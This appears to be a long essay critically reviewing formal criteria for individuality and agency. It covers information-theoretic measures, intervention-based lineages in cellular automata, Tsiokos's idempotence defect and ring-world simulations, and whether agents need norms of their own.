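Hobbes concluded that whether something remains the same depends on what we are asking about. He distinguished "Is this the same body?", which is a question about matter, from "Is this the same man?", which is not. Sameness of matter is the wrong test for agents because a living thing maintains itself by replacing its parts, and a bacterium that kept all its original molecules for a year would be dormant or dead.

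### Carrying information forward

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that individuals are aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They avoid starting with membranes, genes or reproduction, because they want to allow for individuals that lack them.

Write S for the state of the system now, S′ for its state one step later, and E for the state of its surroundings now. The main measures, all in bits, are:

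- **Organismal individuality,** A* = I(S′; S). This is how much the system's present state tells us about its next one.
- **Colonial individuality,** A = I(S′; S | E). This is how much the system's present state tells us if we already know the state of its surroundings.
- **Environmental determination,** nC = I(S′; E | S). This is how much the surroundings tell us if we already know the state of the system.

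A* and nC always add up to the total information that the system and its surroundings together give about the system's next state.

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the measures with a system and an environment that each have two states. They vary how strongly the system's next state depends on its own state, on the environment, and on the combination of the two. The extreme cases are easy to work out if the system and the environment are each 0 or 1 equally often.

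| What the system does | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a random environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes state whenever a random environment is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies an environment that changes one time in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |

The system in the third row has no organismal individuality, because its present state alone does not help predict its next one. But someone who also knows the environment can predict the next state perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes, which contain little information about their surroundings and depend on continual interaction with them.

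The fourth row shows a weakness of A*, which can be positive even when a system preserves no information itself. The system in this row is like a thermometer that takes each reading afresh from the air. The air temperature changes slowly, so one reading helps predict the next, and A* is 0.53 bits. A is 0 because the old reading doesn't improve the prediction once the air temperature is known. Anyone who wants to know whether a system itself preserves information should therefore calculate both.

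A* also can't exceed the entropy of the system's state. A rock that is always in the same state has an entropy of 0, so it carries 0 bits forward even though it never changes. The same is true of a mammal's body temperature if the mammal keeps it perfectly steady. Organisms have both memory and sameness, but A* measures only memory.

### Degrees, levels and boundaries

On this approach, individuality comes in degrees. It can occur at several levels at once, since a cell can carry information forward within a body that does the same. *Community First Theory* reports that individuality can even rise and fall in colonies of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Soon after the first divisions, 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the eight-cell stage, the future behaviour of 27% of cells had become effectively self-determined. Some of the coupling then returned before the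 next division.

To find individuals without already knowing where they are, a researcher has to compare ways of dividing the world into a system and its surroundings. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions, which is 1,022 for ten variables and over a billion for thirty.

Krakauer and colleagues' measures aren't enough by themselves to identify the right division, because A* and A never fall when we enlarge the system. Suppose a system keeps one bit from each step to the next, so that its A* is 1. If we add an unrelated light switch in another country, which also stays as it is, A* rises to 2. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't find exact boundaries and suggest adding a penalty for size. But if the penalty is less than 1 bit per switch, including the switch still raises the score.

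*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes an individual as a subsystem that predicts its own future better than any of its parts, and that would become less predictable if anything were added to it. This definition requires a measure that can fall when something is added, which A* cannot do. Another test is whether the whole carries more information than its parts do separately. The system and the distant switch carry 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so combining them adds nothing.

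### Exact copies

Information about content also can't distinguish two exact copies, because knowing what one contains tells us what the other contains. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, distinguishes them by intervention. If we scratch one of two identical coins, the other stays unscratched.

Doubrovinski directed the work, while the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the results. They apply to cellular automata, the grids of cells with fixed rules that Biehl and Polani also study. The information in them is algorithmic, which means that it depends on the length of the shortest program that could produce one thing from another. A *lineage* is a series of regions, one for each time step, that meets two conditions for some threshold of k bits:

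- **Continuity:** at each step, a program of at most k bits could work out the new contents from the old, and another could work out the old from the new.
- **Integrity:** if an experimenter replaces the contents of an earlier region, the later regions carry the change forward. For at least three quarters of all possible replacements, k extra bits are enough to recover the replacement from the later contents. A short program must also be able to locate the later region.

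Two lineages are *separated* if disturbing one leaves almost no information about the disturbance in the other.

Doubrovinski proves that watching alone is not enough. A row of cells with two layers shows why. The upper layer contains two copies of a pattern and never changes, while the lower layer is blank. In one automaton, the lower layer never changes either. In a second, its contents move one cell to the right at every step. Moving a blank layer makes no visible difference, so the two automata have the same history. But if an experimenter writes something in the lower layer under the copy on the left, it will eventually reach the copy on the right only in the second automaton.

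We also have to measure how much of a disturbance reaches each place, not just whether it makes a difference there. One moving pattern might carry a disturbance along intact, and another might reduce whatever we put into each cell to a single bit, but both would show an effect in the same places.

### One pattern becomes four

The main example is the parity rule. Each cell on a square grid is 0 or 1, and it becomes 1 at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1 now. Suppose a single cell is 1 and the rest are 0. After one step, its four neighbours are 1. After two steps, each diagonal cell has two neighbours that are 1 and the centre has four, so these all become 0. Only the four cells two places north, south, east and west of the start are 1.

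Larger patterns are copied in the same way. A pattern that fits in a square q cells across reappears as four exact copies whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least q. For a square 100 cells across, the copies appear after 128 steps, 256 steps and so on. At other times the four regions may look scrambled, but each still contains enough information to reconstruct the original.

Doubrovinski proves that the four regions are separate individuals by step q at the latest. A disturbance can spread only one cell per step, and the four regions move outwards at that same speed. If we alter the eastern one, the change travels with it but never reaches the others. The result holds for any threshold k from a small constant up to nearly q², or about 10,000 bits for the larger square, so k doesn't have to be chosen carefully.

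If content alone defined individuals, half of the eastern region and the complementary half of the western one would together count as an individual, because they have the size of the original and determine it completely. Doubrovinski excludes these "chimeras" by requiring the cells of an individual to form a connected group.

Under the parity rule, random noise in the same square would also split into four individuals, because the rule copies everything, so a pattern needs very little to have a lineage. Doubrovinski accepts that the definitions don't show whether a parent or the laws of its world produced the offspring. Identity stability of this kind is therefore not evidence that the pattern acts.

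### Splitting and healing

Doubrovinski applies the same approach to the ship of Theseus. Before anyone removes a plank, a disturbance to the ship can affect both the repaired ship and the one later reassembled from the old planks. Afterwards, damage to the stored planks affects only the reassembled ship, and damage to the hull affects only the repaired one. The original ship has therefore split in two, and on this view there is no further fact about which later ship it "really" is.

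This seems right as an account of what happened to the wood. An Athenian court might still have to decide who owns which ship, but it could do so without learning anything more about the ships' histories.

The example fits the formal definition less well than Doubrovinski suggests. If someone scratches a plank shortly before the carpenters replace it, the scratch ends up on the reassembled ship. It reaches the repaired ship only if the carpenters copy it onto the new plank or the damage has already spread. If they replace every plank with a new one of standard shape, the repaired ship eventually shows no trace of earlier disturbances and fails the integrity condition, unless we set a very generous threshold.

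Living things have the same problem. A wound that heals without a scar leaves no trace from which we could reconstruct it, so perfect self-repair destroys the information that integrity requires. Most possible replacements of an animal's contents would also kill it. Building an automaton in which self-repairing membranes mark off individuals is on Doubrovinski's list of open problems. A better criterion for organisms would require each stage to carry disturbances forward for a short time and link the stages into a chain, instead of requiring every disturbance to last forever.

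### Viruses, colonies and joint systems

A virus particle outside a cell is easy to distinguish from its surroundings because a protein shell encloses it, but it does almost nothing. The virus becomes active inside a cell, where it is hard to separate from its host because it relies on the cell's machinery to make its proteins. An earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) describes the virus as one small part of a "chimerical individual" that also includes parts of its host.

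A virus particle breaks down inside the cell, and many new particles emerge. This resembles the splitting of the parity pattern more than the survival of a single thing. The lineage carries information forward, but no particle lasts through the whole cycle. If an agent has to stay the same individual while it does something, the best candidate is the infected cell or the lineage.

An ant colony is the reverse case. Its identity over time is fairly clear, because it continues as workers die and others replace them, much like the repaired ship. Krakauer and colleagues point out that in many species most workers never reproduce, and that the colony may not either, so reproduction isn't what makes it an individual. Its edge at any moment is less clear, since the ants spread out and the colony may occupy several separate places. Doubrovinski's requirement of connectedness would probably force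 us to count the ground between them as part of the colony. Krakauer and colleagues' measures don't require a physical boundary and allow both the ant and the colony to be individuals.

A person can also form a joint system with a machine or with other people. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that such systems can meet the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agents: being a distinct individual, being a source of activity, and regulating that activity by norms. The joint system isn't itself alive, but Tomczyk holds that its living members enable it to meet these conditions.

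Suppose a pilot flies a plane for an hour. During the flight, a disturbance to either one soon affects the other (a fault in the controls, for example, changes what the pilot does), which is a reason to treat them as one system. This joint system ends when the pilot leaves the plane, but the pilot existed before it and continues afterwards. If the joint system is an agent, the pilot's hand movements during the flight belong to two agents at once.

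Groups can last much longer than their members. A committee may replace everyone on it over ten years and remain the same committee if new members learn its procedures and take over its unfinished business. It can also split, with each faction claiming to be the original. As with the two ships, we can describe the split completely without saying which faction is right. But the information measures alone don't determine whether to test the committee, its members or both, so we still have to choose.

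### The idempotence defect

Tsiokos tests stability differently, by checking whether coarse descriptions stop changing. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. For example, rounding 3.7 gives 4, and rounding again still gives 4.

To apply this idea to a system, Tsiokos proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a lens that gives every detailed state a coarse label, such as "healthy" or "damaged".
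2. For each label, start with all the detailed states that have it, in equal proportions.
3. Let the system run for a chosen number of steps while it follows a fixed policy.
4. Find the most common label at the end. If the starting label was x, call this result E(x).

The idempotence defect is the share of labels that fail to settle when we apply E twice:

defect = (number of labels x for which E(E(x)) ≠ E(x)) ÷ (number of labels).

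Suppose that there are three labels and that A typically becomes A, B becomes A, and C becomes B.

| Starting label | Apply E once | Apply E twice | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Yes |
| B | A | A | Yes |
| C | B | A | No |

One label in three fails, so the defect is 1/3.

This test allows healing, unlike the integrity condition. If "injured" becomes "healthy" and "healthy" stays "healthy", the defect is 0 even though the injury leaves no trace.

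The defect can also be 0, the score for perfect stability, when a system loses its identity completely by dying. Suppose that A means "dead", B means "healthy" and C means "injured", and that all three typically become A. Applying E a second time changes nothing, so the defect is 0. In one of Tsiokos's simulations, a system with no viable states also scored 0.

*Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) correctly notes that a map which sends everything to one result has a defect of 0 but only one stable object, so a small defect doesn't show that several distinct things persist. The problem is more serious for a definition of agents, because the one stable object may be a corpse.

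A better test would count labels that map to themselves.

| What the labels typically become | Idempotence defect | Labels that map to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| A → A, B → B, C → C | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| A → A, B → A, C → B | 1/3 | 1 of 3 |
| A → A, B → A, C → A | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| A → B, B → C, C → A | 1 | 0 of 3 |

Unlike the defect, the count distinguishes the first map from the third. If A means "dead", we should also leave A out of the count, since we want to know whether the living system persists. The third map then scores 0 of 2.

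*Six Birds* contains a test of roughly this kind, called the *retention error*. It is the highest probability, across all starting labels, that the system ends with a different label. Tsiokos proves that a version of the defect based on probabilities instead of most common labels never exceeds the retention error. If the system has at least a 90% chance of ending with its starting label, whichever label that is, the defect is at most 0.1. A small defect does not guarantee a small retention error, because when everything collapses into A, the defect is 0 but the retention error is 1.

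Researchers who simulate molecules have used a similar measure for years. They group detailed states into a few long-lived ones and build a table of the probabilities of moving between them. The original version of one standard method chooses the groups that maximise the table's *trace*, the sum of the probabilities of staying in each group (*Markov State Models of Gene Regulatory Networks*, 2016). If three groups have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the trace is 2.4 out of a possible 3. In *Markov State Modeling of Sliding Friction*, Pellegrini, Landes and colleagues (2016) used a later version to reduce about 100 states of a sliding chain of particles to six.

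Probabilities are also more informative than the most common next label. A label that persists 51% of the time and one that persists 99% of the time both map to themselves, but the chance that a system keeps its label through ten periods in a row is only about 0.12% for the first, compared with about 90% for the second.

### What labels leave out

All these tests depend on what the labels include. Tsiokos's labels include position, so a system can score badly just by moving. If a dog walks steadily down a long street and we label it by the house it is passing, no label maps to itself, although it is the same dog throughout.

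We could leave position out and label the dog only as "a brown dog". The label would then persist, but it would also persist if someone replaced the dog with another brown one. Such a label shows only that a certain type of thing is still there. To find out whether it is the same individual, we also have to trace the path from one moment to the next, as we do with Doubrovinski's chains.

The score also depends on the waiting time. Tsiokos's definition allows a wait of zero steps, in which case every label maps to itself and every system scores perfectly. With a wait of a million years, nearly every system would fail. As with self-maintenance, a researcher should fix both the labels and the waiting time in advance.

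### Learning and growth

If an agent's label includes everything it knows, each new fact it learns makes it a different agent. Tsiokos's simulations include a skill that makes the same movements more reliable. In them, a more skilled system counts as the same kind of agent with more empowerment, which is how we usually think of people who practise.

An example shows why we should limit the rate of change rather than the total. Suppose a 10-bit memory replaces its oldest bit with a new, random one at every step. From one step to the next it keeps 9 bits, so its A* is 9 and its nC is 1. Over ten steps it keeps nothing, so its A* is 0. Each stage shares nine tenths of its contents with the next, so at no point does one individual replace another. If we compared only the first stage with the last, we would wrongly conclude that one individual had vanished and another had appeared.

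Doubrovinski's continuity condition gives the more sensible result, because it limits the change at each step but allows the contents to change completely over many steps. Ignoring some small corrections, a system with 1,000 bits of content that can lose at most 10 bits per step needs at least 100 steps to lose them all. The condition also fits how living things grow. Locke held that an oak remains the same plant as it grows from a sapling into a great tree, because its changing parts share one continuing life.

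A definition of agency doesn't need to limit how much an agent may change in total, because remaining the same individual is different from remaining an agent. A series of small changes could turn an agent into something very different. A political party, for example, might drop its policies one by one, sell its offices and end up as a golf club. If each change was small enough, it has been one organisation throughout, and we can test at each stage whether it still maintains itself and has choices. Similarly, a human body begins as a fertilised egg and ends as a corpse, and most of us would say that it can act for only part of that time.

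Sudden changes make identity harder to judge. A severe brain injury can destroy most of a person's memories in a moment while hardly affecting the rest of the body. The change is small if we trace the body, and the individual survives, but it is enormous if we trace the memories. We have to choose which to trace. As Hobbes advised, we can give different answers to "is this the same body?" and "is this the same person?" without contradiction.

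### Agents that last only a moment

Something that existed for only an instant could not meet any of the three criteria. Self-maintenance requires activity that contributes to the system's continued existence, empowerment requires at least one step between an action and its result, and identity through time requires two times to compare. Krakauer and colleagues similarly expect their measures to reveal nothing over very short periods.

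Actions also take time, so this is not only a limitation of the tests. Raising an arm involves a series of movements, which nothing can perform in an instant.

An agent could still exist very briefly. Suppose that a perfect copy of a living adult forms by chance in empty air, lasts for one second and falls apart. During that second its cells repair themselves, and it can start to raise its left hand or its right. It seems to be an agent, since an ordinary person in the same state would be one. Requiring identity over a year would also exclude mayflies.

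It seems enough for an agent to remain the same individual while it acts, even if it doesn't survive until the result. A person who posts a letter and dies before it arrives has still sent it, so we can test identity over a shorter period than the horizon over which we measure choice capacity.

A more difficult case is a relay of a thousand machines that each exist for a millisecond and together raise an arm. If each machine passes its memory to the next, and disturbing one affects those that follow, the series carries information forward and can count as one individual that lasts a second. If the machines pass nothing on and merely happen to push in the right order, no individual lasts long enough to raise the arm, although each machine might perform some much smaller action.

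## The three criteria combined in one definition

Tsiokos proposes that an agent has to pass all three tests at once:

- **Self-maintenance.** Its viability kernel contains at least one state, so there is somewhere it can start from and stay within safe limits indefinitely.
- **Identity stability.** Its idempotence defect is low, so most of its coarse labels settle.
- **Choice capacity.** From the states in its kernel, it has more than 0 bits of empowerment over something outside itself, counting only the courses of action it can afford.

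Before applying the tests, a researcher has to decide what counts as safe, which outside feature to watch, which labels to use, how long to wait, and what policy the system follows in the meantime. Tsiokos compares results only where these choices match.

### Being an agent and making a difference

Tsiokos distinguishes being an agent ("agenthood") from making a difference ("agency"). For example, a company can't sign contracts until registration creates it, and each contract it signs then has effects of its own. Similarly, a system can't act until it exists as a lasting thing with some way of affecting its surroundings. In the simulations, the kernel and the defect measure whether such a thing exists, and empowerment measures how much difference it can make.

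The distinction helps classify things that meet only some of the criteria. Tsiokos thinks that many living things maintain themselves without much control over what happens several steps later, while many machines can act but don't maintain themselves. His account of life requires self-maintenance but not choice, so something could be alive without being an agent.

Under this definition, a system with no empowerment is not an agent. Being able to make a difference is therefore one of the conditions for being an agent, which blurs the distinction between the two. Agents can still differ in how much of a difference they can make.

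### The ring-world

Tsiokos tests the definition on a simulated creature that lives on a ring of squares. A few variables describe its state:

- **Position:** the square it is on.
- **Damage:** whether it is intact or damaged.
- **Phase:** a clock that alternates between two values.
- **Resources:** a store of units that pays for actions and receives periodic top-ups.

Some versions add a skill level. The creature can move LEFT, move RIGHT or REPAIR itself, and nothing happens if it tries an action it lacks the resources for. Random noise can damage it or make it slip. Because the world has a finite number of states, Tsiokos can calculate the measures from a table of probabilities. When the kernel is large, however, he estimates the median empowerment from a sample of states.

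### Order and skill

The clearest results concern empowerment over the creature's position. Tsiokos compares two worlds that differ only in whether the effect of a move depends on the phase. If it does, moving left and then right can have a different result from moving right and then left.

| Median empowerment, in bits | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order matters | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 1.66 |
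| Order does not matter | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

A simpler example without noise shows why the worlds differ only from the second step onward. Suppose a move covers two squares in the first phase and one in the second. Starting in the first phase on a large ring, the creature's four possible two-move sequences take it 3 squares right, 1 right, 1 left or 3 left. That makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. If every move covers one square, left-right and right-left both return it to the start, which leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. After a single move, it has two possible outcomes in either world.

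Tsiokos also compares right-left with left-right from one particular starting state. In the world where order matters, the total variation distance between the two sets of results is 0.672, so someone who saw only the final position could correctly guess the creature's sequence 84% of the time. In the other world the distance is 0.096, which allows a correct guess 55% of the time. Tsiokos treats the two sequences as equivalent in that world, but 55% is slightly better than chance, so order still matters a little.

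Skill makes the creature less likely to slip. Median empowerment over two steps rises from 0.73 bits at skill level 0 to 1.00 at level 1 and 1.34 at level 2. Actions use none of the creature's budget in this experiment, so the increase comes from more reliable movement. The experiment compares fixed skill levels and doesn't show a creature becoming skilled.

### Repair, or standing still?

Tsiokos next asks whether repair makes the creature's identity more stable. The labels record its position, resources and phase, but not damage. He waits two steps because the phase takes two steps to return to its starting value, so no label could settle in one step.

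Without repair, the creature always moves right, and the defect is 1. With repair, it repairs itself whenever it is damaged and has the resources to do so, and otherwise moves right, and the defect is 0. Tsiokos concludes that a thing must spend resources on its own maintenance to remain a stable object.

This conclusion is doubtful because the labels include position, as in the example of the dog walking down a street. An undamaged creature that moves one square to the right at every step on a ring of eight squares, without using any resources, goes from square 0 to square 2 in two steps and to square 4 in two more. Its label never stops changing, so its defect is 1. A creature that repairs itself at every step and never moves could have a defect of 0.

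The two regimes therefore differ both in how much the creature moves and in whether it repairs itself. The labels omit damage, so damage can affect the defect only by changing where the creature goes or what it spends. Tsiokos does not report how far the creature travelled in each regime or include an undamaged walker for comparison, so we can't tell whether repair made the creature more stable or only made it move less.

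A system that has stopped working can also look stable. *To Notch a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) warns of this using a simulated clock, which fails when its hand jumps somewhere unexpected between two ticks. A rule that blocked the hand's normal step reduced the share of ticks with failures from 61% to 7%, but correct steps fell from 534 per thousand to none. In another experiment, a large repair budget reduced failures from 63% to 1% while correct steps rose from 502 to 687 per thousand. Tsiokos therefore reports progress as well as failures. A similar check in the ring-world would report how far the creature moved alongside its defect.

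Labeling the creature "intact" or "damaged" would be more direct. Suppose an intact creature has a 10% chance of damage at each step, and a damaged one can always repair itself in one step.

| After 20 steps | "Intact" typically becomes | "Damaged" typically becomes | Defect | Chance that an intact creature is intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With repair | Intact | Intact | 0 | 91% |
| Without repair | Damaged | Damaged | 0 | 12% |

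The defect is 0 in both rows because a creature can settle into a damaged state as well as a dead one. The probability of staying intact shows what repair achieves. The identity stability criterion can therefore survive this objection, but only with different labels and a different measure.

Tsiokos proves that splitting a label into finer ones can either increase or reduce the number of stable things we find. For example, we could replace "on the ring" with "in the north half" and "in the south half". If the creature has a 1% chance of crossing over at each step, it will stay in its half for ten steps 90% of the time, so the new labels are fairly stable. If the chance is 20%, it will stay that long only 11% of the time.

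### Noise and the cost of repair

To find out when the creature can stay in safe states, Tsiokos varies the chance of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the resources used by a repair from 0 to 7 units, with eight values of each. In this experiment, a state is safe only if the creature is intact and has at least 1 unit of resources. Across the 64 combinations, the kernel ranges from 0 to 56 states and the median empowerment over two steps ranges from 0 to 2.32 bits. Tsiokos reports that both collapse along the same boundary as damage becomes more likely and repairs use more resources.

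The criteria partly overlap by definition, because Tsiokos sets empowerment to 0 whenever the kernel is empty. A creature with an empty kernel might still be able to move left or right for a while, but its empowerment would be 0.

The effect of noise is also less gradual than his description suggests. The kernel doesn't depend on how probable the outcomes are, so if nothing else changes, it should be the same whether the chance of damage is 10% or 70%. Noise can change the kernel only by going from zero to above zero.

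The amount of resources each repair uses matters more. If damage can follow any move, the creature can guarantee that it stays intact only by repairing itself at every step. If it gains 4 units of resources every second step, for example, each repair can use at most 2 units. If repairs use more, no policy keeps it both intact and supplied. This supports the modest conclusion that a creature must take in enough resources to maintain itself, but it also means that its only guaranteed way to survive is to do nothing except repair itself.

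### Are the criteria independent?

Tsiokos also changes the features of the world one at a time and recalculates all three measures. In these tests, safety requires only 1 unit of resources, whether or not the creature is damaged. Empowerment and the defect both use a two-step horizon.

| World | States in kernel | Median empowerment | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64 | 1.66 bits | 0.33 |
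| Order does not matter | 64 | 1.12 bits | 0.33 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.15 bits | 0.33 |
| Skill added | 128 | 1.83 bits | 0.33 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 1.56 bits | 0 |
| Actions cost nothing | 64 | 0.79 bits | 1 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

The table shows that the three criteria are partly independent. Empowerment falls from 1.66 to 1.12 bits when order stops mattering, while the kernel and the defect stay the same. When actions are free, the creature is viable and has options, but its labels never settle. In the world without repair, the defect score is perfect but the kernel is empty.

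The definition sets empowerment to 0 when the kernel is empty, so any system that passes the choice test also passes the self-maintenance test. This makes the self-maintenance condition redundant. Tsiokos could avoid this by measuring empowerment from every state. A guided missile would then have choice capacity without self-maintenance, as it seems to in reality.

The two results without repair are also hard to reconcile. Removing repair gave a defect of 1 in the earlier experiment but gives 0 here, with the same labels and waiting time. Perhaps the creature had enough resources to keep walking in the first case but ran out and stopped in the second. That would also explain why the defect is 1 when actions use no resources. Or an empty kernel may produce a defect of 0 by default. Under either explanation, a defect of 0 doesn't mean that the creature without repair is a stable individual.

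Some of the other rows are surprising too:

- **Unreliable repair improves the defect,** from 0.33 to 0. If repair were what made the creature stable, we would expect the reverse.
- **Repair seems to help for the wrong reason.** The kernel considers the worst case, in which an unreliable repair never works. Yet the kernel still has 64 states when repair is unreliable, and none when the creature can't attempt it. Attempting a repair must therefore help the creature conserve resources, perhaps because it costs less than moving.
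- **Free actions reduce empowerment,** from 1.66 to 0.79 bits. Removing costs should never reduce empowerment from a given state, because the creature can still do everything it could afford before. Something else about this world must have changed, or the median must cover different states.
- **Adding skill doubles the kernel.** This probably happens because each level of skill adds its own copy of the other states, and not because the creature is any safer.

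Tsiokos sets no threshold for a "low" defect, and the choice of threshold decides which of these creatures are agents. If low means at most 0.1, the creature with unreliable repair is the only agent in the table. If low means at most 0.5, five of the seven are agents. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as with many useful concepts, but the stricter one excludes the full system, which the definition was meant to cover.

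### Choosing while staying safe

When summarising the definition, Tsiokos requires an agent to be able to affect the outside world while remaining viable. The calculations don't check for this, because each concerns different behaviour. The kernel contains the states from which some policy would keep the creature safe. Empowerment is calculated over every sequence of actions available to the creature at the start, including those that lead out of the kernel. The defect is calculated for one particular policy, which may be neither the safest nor the one that makes the most difference.

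The creature from the section on self-maintenance, which can store 0 to 3 units of energy, shows the gap. Its kernel is {2, 3}, because with 1 unit it can no longer look for food. Suppose we measure its empowerment over its next energy level.

| Energy now | FEED leads to | REST leads to | Empowerment, all actions | Empowerment, safe actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
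| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With 2 units the creature has two options, but one of them dooms it. With 3 units it has more than one option it can survive. The noisy version of the ring-world is like the first row. If only constant repair guarantees safety, the creature has no safe alternative to repairing itself, so its empowerment while remaining viable is 0 bits, however much it could move around.

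A better joint definition would require at least one state from which two safe courses of action lead to different outcomes, but it should not require every option to be safe. Someone who runs into a burning building to rescue a child is clearly acting, and she is an agent because she also has choices she could survive.

### A lamp that passes and a patient who fails

Even with this improvement, a very simple device can pass all three tests. Imagine a solar lamp whose battery holds 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. It is safe with at least 1 unit, and once it is flat it stops working for good. At each step it can do one of two things:

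- **CHARGE** opens a shutter over the solar panel and adds 1 unit, up to the maximum of 3.
- **FLASH** turns on the light and uses 1 unit.

When it has 2 or 3 units, a radioactive atom and a detector determine what it does. When it has 1 unit, a fixed circuit always makes it charge.

1. **Self-maintenance.** The kernel is {1, 2, 3}, since the lamp can charge from any of these states. If we remove CHARGE, each flash brings it closer to going flat and the kernel is empty. Its own activity therefore contributes to its survival.
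2. **Choice capacity.** With 2 or 3 units, it can safely flash or stay dark, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment over whether there is light.
3. **Identity stability.** If we label it "working" or "flat", both labels persist, so its defect is 0. A working lamp following this policy never goes flat, and we can trace it as the same object throughout.

Few people would call this lamp an agent. Defenders of the definition can accept the lamp as a minimal agent, since they never claimed that all agents are interesting. They could also strengthen the first criterion by requiring organisational closure, which the lamp lacks because it doesn't make or repair its panel, battery or circuit. But this would also exclude most robots and the creature in the ring-world, whose repair is just a change in one variable. A third possibility is that the lamp isn't an agent because it isn't trying to achieve anything,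 in which case the definition needs a further condition.

A person with a terminal illness presents the opposite problem. Suppose she has a month to live and spends it writing a will and making up with her brother. Like the brooding octopus, she has left the viability kernel. Because Tsiokos measures empowerment only from states inside the kernel, her choices don't count either. But she is plainly an agent, and the will she writes may affect her family for decades.

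Replacing "indefinitely" with a time limit and an acceptable risk would let the patient count as an agent again if the period were short enough. But a missile would also count if the period ended before it reached its target. Requiring closure instead would include the patient and exclude the missile.

Something can therefore pass all three tests without being an agent in the ordinary sense, and an agent can fail any one of them in its strict form. The tests could still be useful as a profile. We would learn a good deal about something from a report that it has closure, 2 bits of safe choice and a 91% chance of remaining intact, whether or not we call it an agent.

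### From the ring-world to real systems

The ring-world simulation shows that a researcher can calculate all three measures for the same system, and that a change such as making the order of moves matter can affect one measure without affecting the others. It can't show that real agents have these properties, because Tsiokos built the creature to have a damage variable, a repair action and a list of moves. He acknowledges that the world is deliberately small and that he assumes the creature's actions instead of discovering them.

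This assumption avoids one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is identifying the agent and its actions. In *Looking for papers on general formalizations of agency*, a user of the forum LessWrong asks how to detect anything agent-like in an arbitrary system "without hand-labeling the agent in advance". Someone studying a bacterium would first have to decide where it ends and which chemical changes are its actions, perhaps with the methods that Kenton and colleagues or Biehl and Polani have proposed for finding agents and actions.

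The researcher would also need to estimate the probabilities that Tsiokos could specify. A description with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a full table for each action would have about a trillion entries. Most would be zero in practice, but the rest would still be hard to estimate from observations. Rare fatal outcomes would be especially easy to miss, and a single one can change the kernel.

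Tsiokos mentions several other limits. The worst-case rule for safety may be too strict for some purposes, and the resource store has no specific physical meaning. The world contains only one creature, so it can't represent bargaining or social norms. The simulations also do little to test how a lasting identity or commitment contributes to agency, which is an important gap because the definition includes identity stability.

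He has also proved, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, that repeatedly deleting unsafe states from a finite world leaves the largest possible kernel. This is good evidence that the procedure calculates the kernel correctly, but the kernel could still be the wrong test of agency.

Tsiokos lists the work on his website as a working paper and preprint, and other researchers seem not to have published a response. He has released the code that reproduces the results, so someone could run the undamaged walker through it and find out why removing repair gives a defect of 1 in one experiment and 0 in another.

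## Whether an agent also needs goals of its own

A person with Parkinson's disease maintains herself, stays the same individual from day to day, and has a body that can move in many ways. She meets all three criteria, but her tremor is still not something she does. The solar lamp from the previous section meets them too. Perhaps the three criteria are not enough in either case because an action can succeed or fail, and it is hard to see what would count as success for a tremor or a random flash. If so, the definition needs a fourth criterion, concerning goals.

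### The normativity condition

Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to have goals of its own, which they call the normativity condition. A norm is a standard by which a system's activity can succeed or fail, and for simple systems they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. A bacterium can fail to find food, but a planet has no norm to meet because it can't fail to follow the laws of nature. An agent has to change how it interacts with its surroundings in order to satisfy a norm. The norm must be the system's own, so an observer's approval of the result is not enough.

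They apply this condition to five cases, together with their requirements that an agent be a distinct individual and the active source of the interaction.

| Case | Distinct individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes, it makes its own membrane | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
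| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No, the movements respond to no norm | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother controls the warming | Yes, warmth keeps it alive | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tremor is the only case that the normativity condition excludes by itself. The other non-agents would fail to qualify as agents even without that condition, because none of them is the active source of what happens.

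"Yes" in the fourth column can mean either satisfying a norm or responding to one. Being warmed satisfies a norm of the kitten's body, but the kitten does nothing to bring this about. The bacterium, by contrast, changes how it swims when the concentration of food changes. If satisfying a norm were enough, a tremor would count as an action whenever it happened to shake off a wasp. The condition should therefore require a movement to respond to a norm, not just satisfy one.

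### How self-maintenance could supply norms

David Hume argued that no description of how things are can tell us how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, reply with an idea from Immanuel Kant, that norms come from the conditions that make something possible. If everybody lied all the time, people couldn't communicate by language, so truthfulness is a norm of linguistic communication. They apply the same idea to organisms, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

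1. The processes in a living system run down unless other processes in the system sustain them.
2. The system therefore continues to exist only if its processes do certain things at suitable rates.
3. They can fail to do these things.
4. The system's own organisation therefore sets a standard for its activity, whatever an observer wants from it.

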